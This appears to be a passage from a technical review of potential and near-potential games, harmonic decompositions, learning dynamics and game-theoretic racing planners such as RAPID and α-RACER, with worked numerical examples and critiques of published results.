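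Their own decomposition avoids this by looking only at what players gain from changing strategy. They draw a network in which each node is a combination of strategies and each link is a change of strategy by one player. The flow along a link is the amount that player would gain from the change. The potential part is the flow given by differences in a single function between nodes. The harmonic part is the flow that circulates, with as much entering each node as leaving it. A third, nonstrategic part contains the payoffs that a player's own choice does not affect. Every finite game splits into these three parts in exactly one way, and a game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero.

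In a two-player game, subtracting the row and column averages from each entry of a player's payoff matrix, then adding back the overall average, leaves only the interaction. If both players have the same number of options, half the sum of the two resulting matrices is the interaction they have in common, and half the difference is the harmonic part.

The game between the two wireless links has a harmonic part even though both links want to be on different channels. Sharing a channel adds 4 to link 1's cost and 2 to link 2's. After the subtraction, link 1's matrix contains 2 when the links share a channel and −2 when they do not, and link 2's contains 1 and −1. The common interaction is therefore ±1.5, and the harmonic part is ±0.5 for link 1 and the opposite for link 2. This harmonic part is matching pennies at half the usual stakes, and its loop sum has magnitude 4, as in the earlier test.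 It arises only because the links care to different degrees about avoiding each other, and doubling link 2's costs removes it completely. An engineer who finds a harmonic part should therefore try rescaling the costs before concluding that the agents have opposed interests.

The harmonic part's share of the space of games also grows with the number of options. A game between two players with two options each has eight payoffs, so the space of such games has eight dimensions. The harmonic part, leaving aside the nonstrategic part, accounts for one of them. With ten options each, it accounts for 81 of 200.

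Hwang and Rey-Bellet extend the decomposition to continuous strategies within a bounded range, such as moves between −4 and 4, by replacing the averages with integrals. They also separate out games that are equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game. With two players, these are exactly the games without interaction from the proof above: each payoff is a term in the player's own strategy plus a term in the other's. An example is a prisoner's dilemma in which betraying the other player brings the same benefit whatever the other does. The passing games then split as follows, leaving out terms that an agent cannot influence:

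| Game | Common interaction | Opposed interaction (agent 1, agent 2) | Terms in own move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, b = 1 for both | 2·u1·u2 | none | 2u1² − 6u1, 2u2² − 6u2 |
| Passing, b = 1 and b = 3 | 4·u1·u2 | −2·u1·u2, +2·u1·u2 | 2u1² − 6u1, 4u2² − 18u2 |
| Pursuit, b = 1/2 | none | +u1·u2, −u1·u2 | 1.5u1² − 3u1, 0.5u2² + 3u2 |

The second game, like the wireless links, has a weighted potential even though its interaction is opposed. In the pursuit, the whole interaction is opposed, so discarding it leaves two separate decisions, with minima at u1 = 1 and u2 = −3, far from the equilibrium at (1.5, −1.5). When the opposed part is small, discarding it does much less harm, and one can bound the error.

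### Smooth games without bounds

For smooth games, a more direct approach is to check whether the Jacobian of the pseudo-gradient is symmetric, as it must be if the game has an exact potential. Like any square matrix, the Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. In the pursuit, it has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Its symmetric part has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its antisymmetric part has 1 and −1 off the diagonal. According to *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Letcher and co-authors introduced this split in 2019 and gave the name "Hamiltonian games" to games whose Jacobian is antisymmetric.

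However, splitting the matrix does not generally split the game. Suppose each of two agents has a single control. In a Hamiltonian game, the Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere, so agent 1's slope can depend only on u2 and agent 2's only on u1. The rates at which the two slopes change must also be equal and opposite at every point, so both rates must be constant. Adding a potential game changes both cross-derivatives equally, so the difference between them stays constant. For J1 = u1²·u2² and J2 = −u1²·u2², the difference is 8·u1·u2, so this game cannot be the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. The pursuit game can be written as such a sum because its costs are quadratic.

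Zhou and colleagues propose two decompositions that work for a whole game. They use "vector potential" games in place of Hamiltonian games. The pseudo-gradient of a vector potential game has zero divergence, meaning that it neither spreads out nor contracts. The first decomposition splits a game into an exact potential part and a nearly divergence-free part. In the second, the divergence-free part is exact and the other is only nearly potential. Both require the costs and their first and second derivatives to be square-integrable over the whole space. This rules out the quadratic costs that are standard in control, so the results are more useful for understanding learning than for designing a planner.

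### Harmonic and zero-sum are different properties

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic and zero-sum, but a game can have one property without the other. The contest over relative progress is zero-sum but has no harmonic part. Candogan and colleagues construct harmonic games that are not zero-sum by giving the players different numbers of options. In one, the first player has two options and the second has three. The first player's payoffs are 3, −3 or 0, and the second's are −2, 2 or 0 in the same outcomes. In every outcome, the payoffs sum to zero once each is multiplied by its player's number of options.

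In every harmonic game, the players are in equilibrium when each chooses among its options with equal probability. Almost no harmonic game has an equilibrium without randomisation. In the game where the first player has two options and the second has three, there are infinitely many equilibria, because the second player can mix its options in many ways that leave the first player indifferent.

Under this definition, listing the same option twice can change whether a game is harmonic. Legacci and colleagues therefore use a more general definition, due to Abdou and co-authors, in which each option has a positive weight. It covers every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their options. It also covers some games that aren't zero-sum, such as a siege in which an army chooses whether to attack a fortress and the fortress chooses whether to prepare its defences.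 The army gets −3 if it attacks a defended fortress, 2 if it attacks an undefended one and 0 if it stays away. The fortress gets 1 if it is attacked when defended, −4 if it is attacked when undefended and −1 if it prepares for an attack that never comes. In equilibrium, the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress prepares with probability 2/5.

### How learning behaves

Legacci and colleagues study a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader", in which each player favours the options that would have done best so far, but a penalty keeps it from committing to one too quickly. The continuous-time version converges in potential games, but they prove that in harmonic games almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so play never settles. Even so, each player's total payoff stays within a constant of what its best fixed strategy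 would have earned.

In discrete time, the players can even move away from equilibrium. In matching pennies, a common version of the rule multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η² per round, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per round, until the players cycle endlessly through best replies.

The remedy is for each player to take a trial step, observe the payoffs there, and use them to update from its original position. With the same learning rate, the squared distance in matching pennies then shrinks by almost 4% per round. Legacci and colleagues prove that this method converges to the set of equilibria in every harmonic game if the learning rate is small enough and players observe their payoffs exactly.

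*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the continuous-time rule, without the look-ahead step. In any game and at any noise level, each player comes close to using a single option within a finite time, and play can converge only to an equilibrium without randomisation. In harmonic games, the shocks on average push the players away from mixed strategies, so the regular cycles disappear, and play still does not settle at the mixed equilibrium. A robot that learns from noisy measurements against an opponent is therefore unlikely to end up playing its mixed equilibrium strategy.

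In continuous control problems, penalising effort often has a stabilising effect. If the pursuer and evader take turns making best replies from (0, 0), agent 1 moves to 1, then to 1.67, then to 1.44, and its distance from the equilibrium falls to a third each time, even though no potential guarantees this. But if b is above about 0.71, the process spirals outwards, although the equilibrium exists for every b below 1.

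Gradient descent with small steps converges for all these values of b, but it also converges when b = 2, where the game has no equilibrium, so convergence does not guarantee an equilibrium. When b = 2, it stops at (6, −6), where both slopes are zero but the evader's cost is at a maximum. The evader's cost there is 18, and standing still would reduce it to −18.

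## Games that are nearly potential: bounding the error

Some interactions only just fail the tests for a potential, as when two drivers care almost equally about a near miss. An engineer can still choose a single function, minimise it, and ask how much an agent could gain by abandoning the resulting plan. A game is an α-potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every agent i, any two of its strategies a and a′, and any strategies v of the others,

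|[J_i(a′, v) − J_i(a, v)] − [Φ(a′, v) − Φ(a, v)]| ≤ α.

If α = 0, Φ is an exact potential. Any game with bounded costs meets the definition when α is large enough, even with Φ = 0, so the important question is how small α can be.

Let (a*, v*) be a point where Φ is smallest. If agent i switches from a* to a, it gains

J_i(a*, v*) − J_i(a, v*) ≤ Φ(a*, v*) − Φ(a, v*) + α ≤ α.

The first inequality is the definition, and the second holds because Φ is no lower at (a, v*). No agent can therefore gain more than α by deviating alone, so the plan is an α-Nash equilibrium. If the solver stops within ε of the minimum, the bound becomes α + ε. The definition also implies that if agents in a finite game take turns and switch only when they gain more than α, every switch lowers Φ, so the switching must end.

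The idea grew out of the decomposition of finite games into potential and harmonic parts. In two 2013 papers, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measured how far a game is from a potential game by comparing what players gain from unilateral changes. They showed that players who take turns still converge if the game is close enough to a potential game, according to *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025). Guo, Li, Maheshwari, Sastry and Wu then introduced α-potential games for finite games with states, and Guo, Li and Yufei Zhang extended them to general dynamic games.

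### Finding α

For a finite single-stage game, a linear program finds the best Φ. Its unknowns are α and the value of Φ at every combination of strategies, and each possible switch by one agent adds two linear constraints. In the example of the two wireless links, sharing a channel costs link 1 four units and link 2 two units, so the cost changes around the four-step loop add up to −4. The changes in Φ must add up to zero, so the four errors add up to −4 and at least one has a size of 1 or more. Setting Φ to 3 when the links share a channel and 0 otherwise achieves α = 1. Doubling link 2's costs first would make α = 0 achievable.

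In a game with states, a policy assigns probabilities to actions, so there are infinitely many possible policy switches. The program is then semi-infinite, with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. *Closed-loop α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games via a BSDE Approach* (Li and Zhang, 2026) states that the optimal value of such a program is the smallest possible α for a finite game. It adds that the method does not carry over directly to continuous time, where the strategies form an infinite-dimensional space.

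For differential games, researchers use the straight-line construction from the derivative test, which runs from a fixed plan z to the plan u. It gives a function Φ even if the cross-derivatives differ, and the size of their difference bounds the error. With two agents, one move each, and a constant gap g between the two cross-derivatives, the slopes of J1 and Φ with respect to u1 differ by g·(u2 − z2)/2. When agent 1 changes its move, the error is this difference in slopes times the size of the change.

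Hao and Shi (2026) state the general version in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. For each pair of agents, the gap is the difference between how much a change in each agent's plan alters the other's marginal cost. In general, α is at most twice the worst-case sum of one agent's gaps with all the others. Hao and Shi drop the factor of 2 whenever zero is a permitted control, but that is valid only if the straight line also starts at zero.

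### The pursuit with its opposed part removed

In the pursuit, the cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so g = 2. Starting from z = (0, 0), the construction gives

Φ = 1.5u1² − 3u1 + 0.5u2² + 3u2,

which is what remains when one drops the opposed interaction. If both moves must lie between −3 and 3, the error for agent 1 is at most 3 × 6 = 18, reached when agent 2 is at one end of its range and agent 1 jumps from one end to the other. The same holds for agent 2.

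No other function has a smaller maximum error on this range. On the four-step loop through the corners, starting at (−3, −3) with agent 1 moving first, the interaction lowers the mover's cost by 18 at every step, and everything else cancels around the loop. The four errors therefore add up to −72 for any Φ, so at least one must have magnitude 18 or more.

The minimiser of Φ is (1, −3). With agent 2 at −3, agent 1's best move is to 2, which lowers its cost from 13.5 to 12. With agent 1 at 1, agent 2's best move is to −2, which lowers its cost from −3.5 to −4. The agents can therefore gain 1.5 and 0.5, compared with the guaranteed bound of 18. Widening the range to [−30, 30] raises α to 1,800 but changes neither the plan nor the gains.

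The guarantee is loose because α covers the longest switches anywhere in the range, while the gains depend on the error near the plan. It is even looser when the coupling is weak. With b = 0.1 instead of 0.5, α on the original range falls only to 3.6, more than three times agent 1's total cost of about 1.01, although neither agent could gain more than about 0.001.

A function with a larger α can even give a better plan. If the straight line starts at the true equilibrium, (1.5, −1.5), the construction gives

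Φ = 1.5(u1 − 1.5)² + 0.5(u2 + 1.5)².

When Φ is built at the equilibrium, its error reaches 27 on the range from −3 to 3, but its minimiser is exactly the equilibrium. Building Φ there requires already knowing the equilibrium, but one can start from another plan, minimise Φ, and rebuild it at each plan this produces. Starting from (1, −3), the procedure gives (2, −2), (1.67, −1) and (1.33, −1.33), converging to the equilibrium. In this example it amounts to simultaneous best replies, so it spirals outwards when b is above about 0.71.

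### More agents, stronger coupling, more asymmetry

Hao and Shi revisit a network game in which each of N agents controls its own position X_i. It pays for its control, for missing its goal at the end, and for its distance from the others, through the running cost

(1/N)·Σ_j q_ij·(X_i − X_j)².

For open-loop controls, the bound is

α ≤ (C/N)·max_i Σ_j |q_ij − q_ji|,

where C depends on the horizon and the size of the coefficients but not on N. The agents' goals may differ freely.

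Whether adding agents shrinks the bound depends on how many others each agent interacts with. Suppose q_ij and q_ji differ by 0.1 for every pair that interacts. If all pairs interact, the sum grows with N and the bound stays close to 0.1·C. If each agent interacts with only four others, the bound is 0.4·C/N, which shrinks as the group grows. It shrinks because the cost includes a factor of 1/N, which weakens each coupling as agents are added. Without that factor, the bound would stay at 0.4·C. The factor is plausible for a crowd in which people react to the average, but the danger to two robots about to collide does not fall when more robots are added to the warehouse.

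Guo, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Distributed Games with Jumps*, study crowds whose members also receive sudden random shocks. The interaction can be almost any smooth function of the distance between two people, so it can describe flocking as well as avoidance. They prove that α = 0 whenever the network is symmetric. Otherwise α falls at a polynomial or logarithmic rate, depending on the number of players, how many neighbours each has and how quickly the asymmetry fades. A logarithmic rate is very slow, since increasing the number of agents N from 100 to 10,000 only halves a quantity proportional to 1/ln N.

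For linear dynamics and quadratic costs in general, Hao and Shi allow agents to move one another's states. Their bound is

α ≤ L²·max_i Σ_{j≠i} Λ_ij.

L is a limit on the size of each agent's control signal over the horizon. Λ_ij is a sum over products of variables. Each term is the difference between the weights that agents i and j put on the same product, multiplied by a limit on how far the two agents can move the variables in it. An agent's penalty on its own control does not matter, and neither does random noise of fixed strength.

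In one example, agent 2's cost penalizes its distance from agent 3 with a weight of 1/N², and agent 3's cost does not depend on agent 2. The bound is L²·T·e^T/N² for a horizon of length T, which shrinks faster with N than the 1/N rate from an earlier method. But the factor T·e^T grows quickly with the horizon, from 2.7 at T = 1 to 742 at T = 5. Much of this growth comes from the method of proof. Bounding the two positions directly here replaces T·e^T with T²/2, which is 12.5 at T = 5. An engineer who needs a useful number is therefore better off deriving the bound for the specific system.

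Minimising this kind of Φ also takes more work than minimising an ordinary potential, because evaluating the straight-line integral requires calculating how the state would change if all the controls were scaled down. Hao and Shi do this by tracking both the state and its response to each agent's control. With n state variables and N agents, the enlarged problem has n(N + 1) variables, or 440 for ten robots with four state variables each. In the network game, where each control moves only its own agent's state, the enlarged problem has only 2n variables.

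The minimisation reduces to a standard linear-quadratic problem, which may not have a solution. A sufficient condition for one is that the enlarged matrix of weights is positive semidefinite. This matrix has a zero block on its diagonal next to the agents' state weights, so it is positive semidefinite only if those weights are all zero. In practice, one has to check that the Riccati equation has a suitable solution.

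### Why feedback weakens the bounds

Feedback policies add a source of error that need not shrink as the number of agents grows. Li and Zhang consider N identical agents coupled only through the average of their states. With open-loop controls, α is at most of order 1/N. With feedback policies, their bound on α does not grow with N but need not shrink.

The same cause eliminated the potential in the two-step passing example. When one agent changes its policy, the average shifts by an amount of order 1/N, and each of the other agents adjusts its control by a similar amount. Each agent's effort changes only slightly, but N − 1 agents make this adjustment, so a potential that includes everyone's effort can change by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. Li and Zhang conclude that α itself may stay positive in the limit. A bound that stays positive does not prove this, since a tighter bound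 might still go to zero.

### Bounding the trajectory instead of the gain

A small α gives little information about where the agents will go. In the pursuit, the approximate plan leaves the agents 5 apart, compared with 3 at the equilibrium. An engineer predicting motion would rather have a bound on the trajectory error.

Varga (2024), in *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games*, bounds the error for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. He compares each agent's Hamiltonian, which combines its running cost and the value of changing the state, to the Hamiltonian of an exact potential game. The distance between the two games is the largest difference between these Hamiltonians' derivatives with respect to an agent's control. If this distance is at most Δ, the games' state trajectories differ by at most C(t)·Δ, where the factor C(t) depends on the elapsed time t. This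 bound is linear in Δ, whereas the relation in an earlier result by Varga was nonlinear.

The coefficient C(t) is difficult to use. It grows exponentially with time even if both systems are stable, because it depends on the size of the system matrices, not on whether the motion dies out. It also divides by the size of a small perturbation that the paper does not specify, so one cannot compute it from the costs and dynamics alone. The proof treats one term as approximately zero, and the paper contains no numerical test. For now, computing both trajectories in a few representative cases is a better guide to the error.

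### Learning a potential

A plan only has to withstand deviations from itself, so an engineer doesn't need a function that matches the agents' incentives everywhere. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to learn a potential by reinforcement learning. For each candidate Φ, it finds a joint policy that is an equilibrium when every agent maximises Φ, and then finds each agent's best reply under its real reward. The error for agent i is the amount by which Φ falls when the agent switches to its best reply, plus the amount by which its own reward rises. The racing planner α-RACER also relies on a learned near-potential function.

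Neither amount can be negative, so if their sum is at most α for every agent, no agent can gain more than α. The sum can be zero even if the game has no potential.

To improve Φ, the method shifts Φ's parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, measuring the largest error each time. It then moves the parameters in whichever direction gave the smaller error. Training takes a lot of computation because each measurement requires approximately solving a cooperative game and finding a best reply for every agent.

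Kalanther and colleagues compare it with two standard methods. In IPPO, each agent learns separately from its own reward, and in MAPPO, the agents jointly maximise their total reward. The first test uses a family of two-player games with two options per player. A parameter κ turns the game from one of mixed interests (κ = 0) into matching pennies (κ = 1). The table gives the most either player could still gain by deviating.

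| Method | κ = 0 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NePPO | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0 |
| IPPO | 0 | 0 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | 0.011 |
| MAPPO | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | not applicable |

NePPO's results are good, but the learned function explains little of them. In this test, the function is minus the squared distance from a point (p, q), where p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing their second options. Its maximum is at (p, q), so learning the function amounts to searching directly for a pair of probabilities from which neither player gains by deviating. Any game with an equilibrium has such a function, as noted in the discussion of the broader definition of potential games. MAPPO maximises the total reward, which is a different goal from finding an equilibrium, so its poor results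 are unsurprising.

The second, more demanding test puts six agents in a simulated world where some collect food and the others try to tag them. Most agents see only part of what is happening. The learned function is a weighted average of the agents' rewards, with weights that a small neural network computes from the state. The largest possible gain from deviating was estimated at 11.14 for NePPO, 23.90 for IPPO and 51.78 for MAPPO. These estimates come from training a best reply, so the true gains may be larger. The paper does not prove that NePPO's training converges.

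State-dependent weights may be important when agents have opposed interests. In the pursuit, a weighted sum of J1 and J2 with fixed positive weights always has its minimum where both moves are zero or have the same sign. The moves have opposite signs at the equilibrium, so minimizing such a sum can't produce the equilibrium.

### Potentialness as a predictor

Bichler and colleagues ask whether closeness to a potential game predicts if learning agents will settle. They take the changes in payoff from all unilateral switches, split them into a potential and a harmonic part, and define

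potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part).

Potentialness is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a harmonic game such as matching pennies. For the two wireless links, each switch changes the potential part by 3 and the harmonic part by 1, so the potentialness is 0.75. Doubling link 2's costs raises the potentialness to 1 without changing either link's preferences, so the measure depends on the units of the payoffs.

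The study generated a million games for each of several combinations of the number of players and the number of options, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. Larger games had lower potentialness on average and varied less. Games with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict equilibrium without randomisation, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. The learning rules in question can reliably settle only at this kind of equilibrium.

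They then ran a learning rule in which all players update at once and shift probability towards options that have done well. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could improve its payoff by more than one part in a hundred million. Among games with a strict equilibrium, those with a potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged and those above 0.6 mostly did. The pattern was the same from random starting points, but games with similar potentialness still differed widely in how often they converged.

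The measure also separated several economic games by whether learning converged. Learning failed to converge in the all-pay auction, where losers pay their bids too and potentialness is very low. It converged in first-price and second-price auctions and in contests where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, which all have higher potentialness. In experiments that varied the share of the harmonic part, learning in each game began to converge at the point where a strict equilibrium appeared. In a small game, searching directly for such an equilibrium might therefore be just as informative as measuring potentialness.

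Potentialness is of limited use for robots. Computing it requires a matrix with about 10,000 entries for two agents with five options each, and more than 10 million for four such agents. It also requires that each agent have finitely many options, and it does not measure how much an agent could gain by leaving a particular plan.

### When the approximation is good enough

Once a plan exists, re-optimising each agent's own cost is more informative than a general bound. The check of a plan from potential iLQR is an example.

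Take three agents who each care twice as much about the next agent as that agent cares about them. They have no weighted potential. Suppose each pair needs a clearance of 3, each agent pays u_i² plus c_ij·(3 − u_i − u_j)² for each of the other two, and agent 1's effort costs double. The coefficients are c_12 = c_23 = c_31 = 2 and c_21 = c_32 = c_13 = 1. Replacing both coefficients in each pair with their average, 1.5, gives a single function to minimise:

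| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at the true equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| Move that minimises the averaged function | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Possible gain from deviating | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If moves can range from 0 to 3, the error of this function can reach 9, several times any agent's cost. But the possible gains are below half a percent of the costs of agents 2 and 3, which is probably less than the uncertainty in the cost weights, so the approximation is good enough for planning.

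The gain also indicates how far an agent might deviate from the plan. If an agent's cost is roughly quadratic in its own move, with second derivative m, a possible gain of G corresponds to a deviation of √(2G/m). Here m is 8 for agents 2 and 3, so they would each change their move by about 0.05. If m were 0.08, the same gain would correspond to a change of 0.5, which could matter in a narrow corridor. Robots programmed to follow the plan will not deviate, but human drivers might.

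By the same standard, the truncated pursuit is too inaccurate for prediction, because agent 1 could save 11% of its cost and both agents would change their moves by 1. The plan (1, −3) could still be a first guess for a solver that handles the opposed interaction.

A bound on α is more useful when nobody can check every plan, for example when a designer needs a guarantee for all starting positions or wants to know whether adding robots will make the approximation worse. The designer should first rescale the costs, restrict the controls to the range the robots will use, and then compare α with the agents' costs. If α is larger than the costs, as with b = 0.1 in the pursuit, the guarantee is no reason to trust the plan or to reject it.

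## Racing: keeping a potential in a contest

For two cars racing on separate tracks, −r1 − r2 is a potential, where r_i is car i's progress along the track over the planning horizon. The same potential works on a shared track if the plans are open-loop, the cars affect each other only by having to avoid collisions, and both must obey the same collision rule. Minimising it under that rule then gives a generalized Nash equilibrium.

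But minimising the potential can produce odd racing, in which the leader lets its rival past. Suppose a car with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second is just ahead of one with a top speed of 1.8 on a narrow stretch, and only the front car can reach a gap at the side. If the front car stays in front, both cars advance 1.5 metres in the next second, for a total of 3. If it pulls into the gap, it advances 1.4 metres and the rear car advances 1.8, for a total of 3.2. Both outcomes are equilibria, because the front car's best response to a rival that is certain to drive through is to pull aside. Minimising the potential selects the second, where the total is larger.

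### Rewarding closeness

Jia, Bhatt and Mehr (2023), in *RAPID*, get more competitive behaviour from a potential by rewarding each car for staying close to the others. Car i minimises

J_i = −r_i + c·Σ_t Σ_{j≠i} d_ij(t)²,

where d_ij(t) is the distance between cars i and j at time t, and c is a weight on aggressiveness. (The paper calls it α.) The cars must also stay on the track and keep a minimum distance apart. The potential is

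P = −Σ_i r_i + c·Σ_t Σ_{i<j} d_ij(t)².

This is the earlier result for symmetric coupling costs, except that closeness now lowers the cost.

The reward replaces a more selective one from an earlier paper, *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018). In that planner, a drone gets a bonus for moving towards its rival only when the rival has to change its path to avoid a collision. The bonus per metre is proportional to the Lagrange multiplier on the rival's collision constraint, which measures how much progress the rival would lose.

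RAPID's objective always rewards closeness between cars, on the assumption that every car benefits from it. With car 1's own progress fixed, its cost is the same whether car 2 is one metre behind it or one metre ahead, so the objective has no penalty for being overtaken. It also omits the front car's incentive to pull away. In a one-step version on a straight track, car 1's cost is −x1 + c·(x1 − x2)², where x1 and x2 are the cars' positions. This cost is lowest when car 1 leads by 1/(2c). With c = 0.25, a car that leads by more than 2 metres could lower its cost by braking.

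The cars still block and overtake. The closeness term moves the front car sideways onto the rear car's line, and the collision constraint then keeps the rear car from driving through it. The closeness term first makes the rear car catch up, and the progress term then makes it overtake.

Jia and colleagues also switch the weight c between two values. Before each plan, the planner averages the squared distances from its own car to the others and uses the larger c only if the average is below a threshold. This weakens the incentive to brake when the others are far behind. Since c stays constant within a plan, each planning problem keeps its exact potential. But with more than two cars, the average can exceed the threshold even when one rival is close. If the threshold is 9 square metres and a car has one rival 1 metre behind it and another 10 metres away, the average is 50.5, so the planner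 uses the smaller c even though the car should be defending against the nearer rival.

### What the front car gets wrong

The pursuit example from the discussion of opposed interests shows the drawback of the substitution. Agent 1 is the front car, which tries to block, and agent 2 is the rear car, which tries to get a clear line. The sideways gap between their lines is s = 3 − u1 − u2, and their costs are J1 = u1² + s²/2 and J2 = u2² − s²/2. The symmetric substitute changes the minus sign in J2 to a plus. The front car then predicts that the rear car will help close the gap, and plans u1 = u2 = 0.75.

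The table compares this with other ways for the front car to choose its move. In every row, the rear car makes its true best reply, u2 = u1 − 3.

| How the front car plans | Its move u1 | Rear car's reply u2 | Gap s | Front car's cost J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores blocking | 0 | −3 | 6 | 18 |
| Assumes the rear car also wants closeness | 0.75 | −2.25 | 4.5 | 10.69 |
| Assumes the rear car will hold its line | 1 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
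| Plays the equilibrium | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Moves first and anticipates the reply | 2 | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The symmetric substitute works much better than not trying to block, but the front car moves only half as far as in equilibrium. The substitute even does worse than a front car that has the same reward for blocking but naively predicts that the other cars will hold their course. A fair test of RAPID would therefore include such an opponent.

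### RAPID's races

Jia and colleagues first raced RAPID in simulation against a planner that computes best responses in turn and uses sensitivity terms like those of Spica and colleagues. Both planned half a second ahead and used the same optimiser. RAPID won 36 of 50 races and took 0.051 seconds per plan on average, compared with 0.215 seconds for the other planner.

The win rate is evidence that RAPID had an advantage on that track, but some of the wins came from one manoeuvre. RAPID could push its opponent against the outer boundary at the first corner, and the opponent stayed stuck there until RAPID had passed. An opponent that recovered better might have lost fewer races.

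RAPID's mean solve time rose from 0.078 seconds with two agents to 0.548 with ten, while the other planner's rose from 0.217 to 1.456. Both times grew about sevenfold, although the paper also concludes that RAPID scales better. RAPID is consistently faster, but with ten agents it needs more than five of its 0.1-second time steps to compute a plan.

In the hardware races, small quadcopters running RAPID faced a reactive planner that treats other agents as obstacles moving at constant velocity. The quadcopter that started in front had a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, and the one behind had a limit of 1.8. RAPID overtook in all 10 races it started from behind and kept its lead in 8 of the 10 it started in front. Its results from in front are more informative, because RAPID was then the slower agent. Against two reactive opponents, it finished first in 11 of 15 races, including 3 of the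 5 in which it started in front with the lowest speed limit. There were no collisions in any of the hardware races.

Jia and colleagues did not race two reactive planners against each other under these speed limits, so it is unclear how many of the overtakes were due to speed alone. The reactive planner, like the front car in the first row of the table, has no term for blocking.

### Learning a near-potential from simulated races

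*α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024) keeps the rivalry in each car's objective and accepts an approximate potential. At each time step, a car's reward is the change in its lead over whichever rival is furthest along. The car maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can gain by slowing that rival.

The cars choose among driving styles instead of among all possible controls. A controller follows a reference path, and five numbers determine the style:

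- how tightly the car tracks the path
- how fast it drives relative to the best single-car racing line
- how far it moves sideways to overtake
- how quickly its reactions fade with distance
- how strongly it moves across to block a faster car behind

The controller observes the other cars, so the policies are feedback policies. The dynamics are coupled, because when two cars come too close, the simulator halves the front car's speed and cuts the rear car's to a third. An exact potential would be hard to find here, but one can look for a function Φ with a small α.

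Kalaria and colleagues simulated 4,000 races of 50 seconds, each between three cars with random styles. They trained neural networks to predict each car's long-run value from the state and all the cars' styles. They trained another network, Φ, to change by the same amount as a car's value when only that car changes style. During a race, the planner maximises Φ over the 15 numbers that describe the three cars' styles and uses the five for its own car.

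On the training samples, the mismatch was at most 10% of the value function's range, with a median of about 2%. In states from a race, the planner's own car could gain at most 3% of that range by choosing another style. These results are encouraging, but the guarantee that maximising Φ gives an approximate equilibrium depends on the largest mismatch over all states and styles, which a sample can underestimate. The 3% figure covers only the planner's own car and excludes manoeuvres outside the five-number family.

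A mismatch of 3% of the value function's range could also still decide a close race, because that range includes poor driving styles that lose a lot of time. If the cars never interacted, the sum of their progress would be an exact potential for these rewards. A function that ignored interaction might therefore have a fairly small mismatch too, but the paper does not report that mismatch for comparison.

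Kalaria and colleagues then raced α-RACER in simulation 99 times against each of five kinds of opponent. Both opponents in a race used the same method. α-RACER started equally often from the front, middle and rear, and opponent 1 always started ahead of opponent 2.

| Opponents' method | Wins for α-RACER | Wins for opponent 1 | Wins for opponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-RACER, giving less weight to the future | 61 | 28 | 10 |
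| α-RACER, giving more weight to the future | 52 | 40 | 7 |
| α-RACER, trained on 400 races | 76 | 16 | 7 |
| Best responses in turn, planning 2 seconds ahead | 73 | 22 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | 91 | 7 | 1 |

Three equally good planners would win about 33 races each if starting positions balanced out, so α-RACER was clearly stronger than all of these opponents. The last two results are weaker evidence about the opponents' methods in general. The best-response opponent may differ from the published planners because their code was not available. The self-play opponent lacked the tactical layer of the method it was based on, and Kalaria and colleagues acknowledge that more training or tuning might improve it.

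### Why winning does not show equilibrium play

A planner can win by exploiting an opponent's mistakes, but it may have to leave the equilibrium to do so. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats an opponent who always chooses rock. The equilibrium strategy, choosing each option a third of the time, wins only a third of the rounds against that opponent. With three cars, an equilibrium strategy does not even guarantee an equal share of wins, because both opponents may leave the equilibrium at the same time.

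Playing a Nash equilibrium may bring little advantage in a race. In *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, Cinar and Laine (2024) simulated two-car races with four ways of planning: predicting that the other car will keep a constant velocity, computing a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the planning car moves first and the other replies, and assuming the reverse. They ran every combination from 2,000 starting positions. Nash planning gave almost no advantage over constant-velocity prediction. In their game, the car behind is responsible for avoiding a collision, so a front car that takes the other's plan as fixed has no reason to block.

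Cars that planned as if they moved first had the lowest costs, as the last row of the pursuit table suggests. But when both cars planned this way, they lasted an average of only 21 of the 50 time steps before a collision or another safety violation, compared with about 40 when both were Nash planners. A potential over open-loop plans cannot represent first-mover planning, because each agent treats the others' plans as fixed.

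### Racing without a potential

Recent planners mostly give the vehicles different roles. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied races between two drones in which only the trailing drone is penalised for coming too close. Rescaling the costs cannot make this coupling symmetric, so they solved the game with PATH, the general solver that was slower than potential minimisation in the earlier comparison.

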